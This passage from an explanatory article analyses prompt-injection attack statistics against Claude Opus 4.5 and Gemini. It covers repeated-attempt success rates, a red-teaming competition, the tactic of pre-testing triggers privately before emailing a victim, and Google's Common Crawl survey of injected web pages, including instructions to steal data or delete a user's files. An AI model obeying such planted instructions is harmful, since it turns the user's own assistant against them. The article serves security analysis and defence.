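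Real attempts aren't independent, which can make the formula inaccurate. According to Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, reported by The Decoder, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. The formula's prediction is fairly close for ten attempts, at 38.2%, but far too high for 100, at 99.2%.

A likely reason is that some attacks are much harder than others. Suppose the model never gives in to 37% of them and fails 7.5% of the time on each attempt at the rest. The average for a single attempt is still 4.7%, but the totals become:

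```
after 10 attempts:   0.63 × (1 − 0.925^10)  ≈ 34%
after 100 attempts:  0.63 × (1 − 0.925^100) ≈ 63%
```

This explanation matches the published figures almost exactly, though a less clear-cut mix of easy and hard cases could also fit them. It shows how an attacker can fail 100 times at one goal and succeed quickly at another.

The competition had a similar pattern. Participants attacked Claude Opus 4.5 about 12,000 times, or roughly 324 times per scenario if they spread the attacks evenly. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, they should have broken about 30 of the 37 scenarios, but they broke 13.

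For Gemini, dependence that helps the attacker is more worrying. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks on the models they had originally beaten, the attacks worked about half the time or more on several of them, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attacker can therefore test triggers on their own Gemini account, where failures have no consequences and nobody is watching, and send the victim only one that works. The victim may then receive a single email with a success rate of 50% rather than 8.5%.

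Successes against Gemini 2.5 Pro became more frequent somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, perhaps because participants had found a good strategy and begun copying it from each other. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so the average attempt is a poor guide to what a skilled attacker can do.

Attacks can also depend on each other in ways that help Google. After detecting one email, Google can block the sender, update a classifier and stop thousands of copies of the same trigger. The speed of this response affects a user's risk as much as the first email's success rate does, but a test on a model with its filters off can't measure it.

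### Attacks outside research

All the rates given so far come from people who were invited to attack or who were looking for flaws to report. To find out what other people were trying, Google surveyed public web pages and published the results in April 2026. The survey used Common Crawl, an archive that saves 2 to 3 billion pages a month.

Google searched the archive for phrases typical of prompt injection, such as text that tells an AI to ignore its instructions. Most matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. Gemini then judged whether the text looked out of place on the page, and people checked the results.

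Many of the real injections were pranks, such as hidden text telling an AI assistant to change its tone. Some website owners used injections to add context to AI summaries, and others used them to get assistants to recommend their business over competitors. One site tried to keep AI agents away by luring them to a page that never finishes loading.

A smaller group was malicious. Google found a few attempts to steal data, and several sites with instructions to delete all the files on the user's computer, though it considered these unlikely to work. Most of the malicious cases looked like experiments by individual website owners. Google didn't find many uses of the more advanced theft methods that researchers had published in 2025.

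The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the underlying counts, so the increase could be a small number of pages. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated because AI agents can now do more for an attacker who hijacks them, and attackers can use agents to automate their own work.

Other researchers were finding injections on live websites at about the same time. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint detected some. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, an academic study by Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), points out that an injection can come from a site's owner, an outside attacker or someone who contributes content to the site. A page can therefore be unsafe for an agent even when the site's owner is trustworthy.

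Google's survey counts triggers found on web pages, whether or not they ever worked on anyone's assistant. The competition measures how often attempts succeed under generous conditions. Multiplying the survey's count by the competition's success rate wouldn't give the number of victims, because most planted triggers are much cruder than the competition's, and many may never reach an agent with access to anything valuable.

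The survey also misses the routes that most attacks on Gemini have used. Common Crawl doesn't include private emails, calendar invitations, shared documents, phone notifications or most social media. An attacker who wants a particular person's data has little reason to put the trigger on a public page where Google can find it. Counts of the injections that Google's classifiers catch in Gmail and Calendar would be much better evidence of the danger to Gemini users, though they would still miss the attacks that get through.
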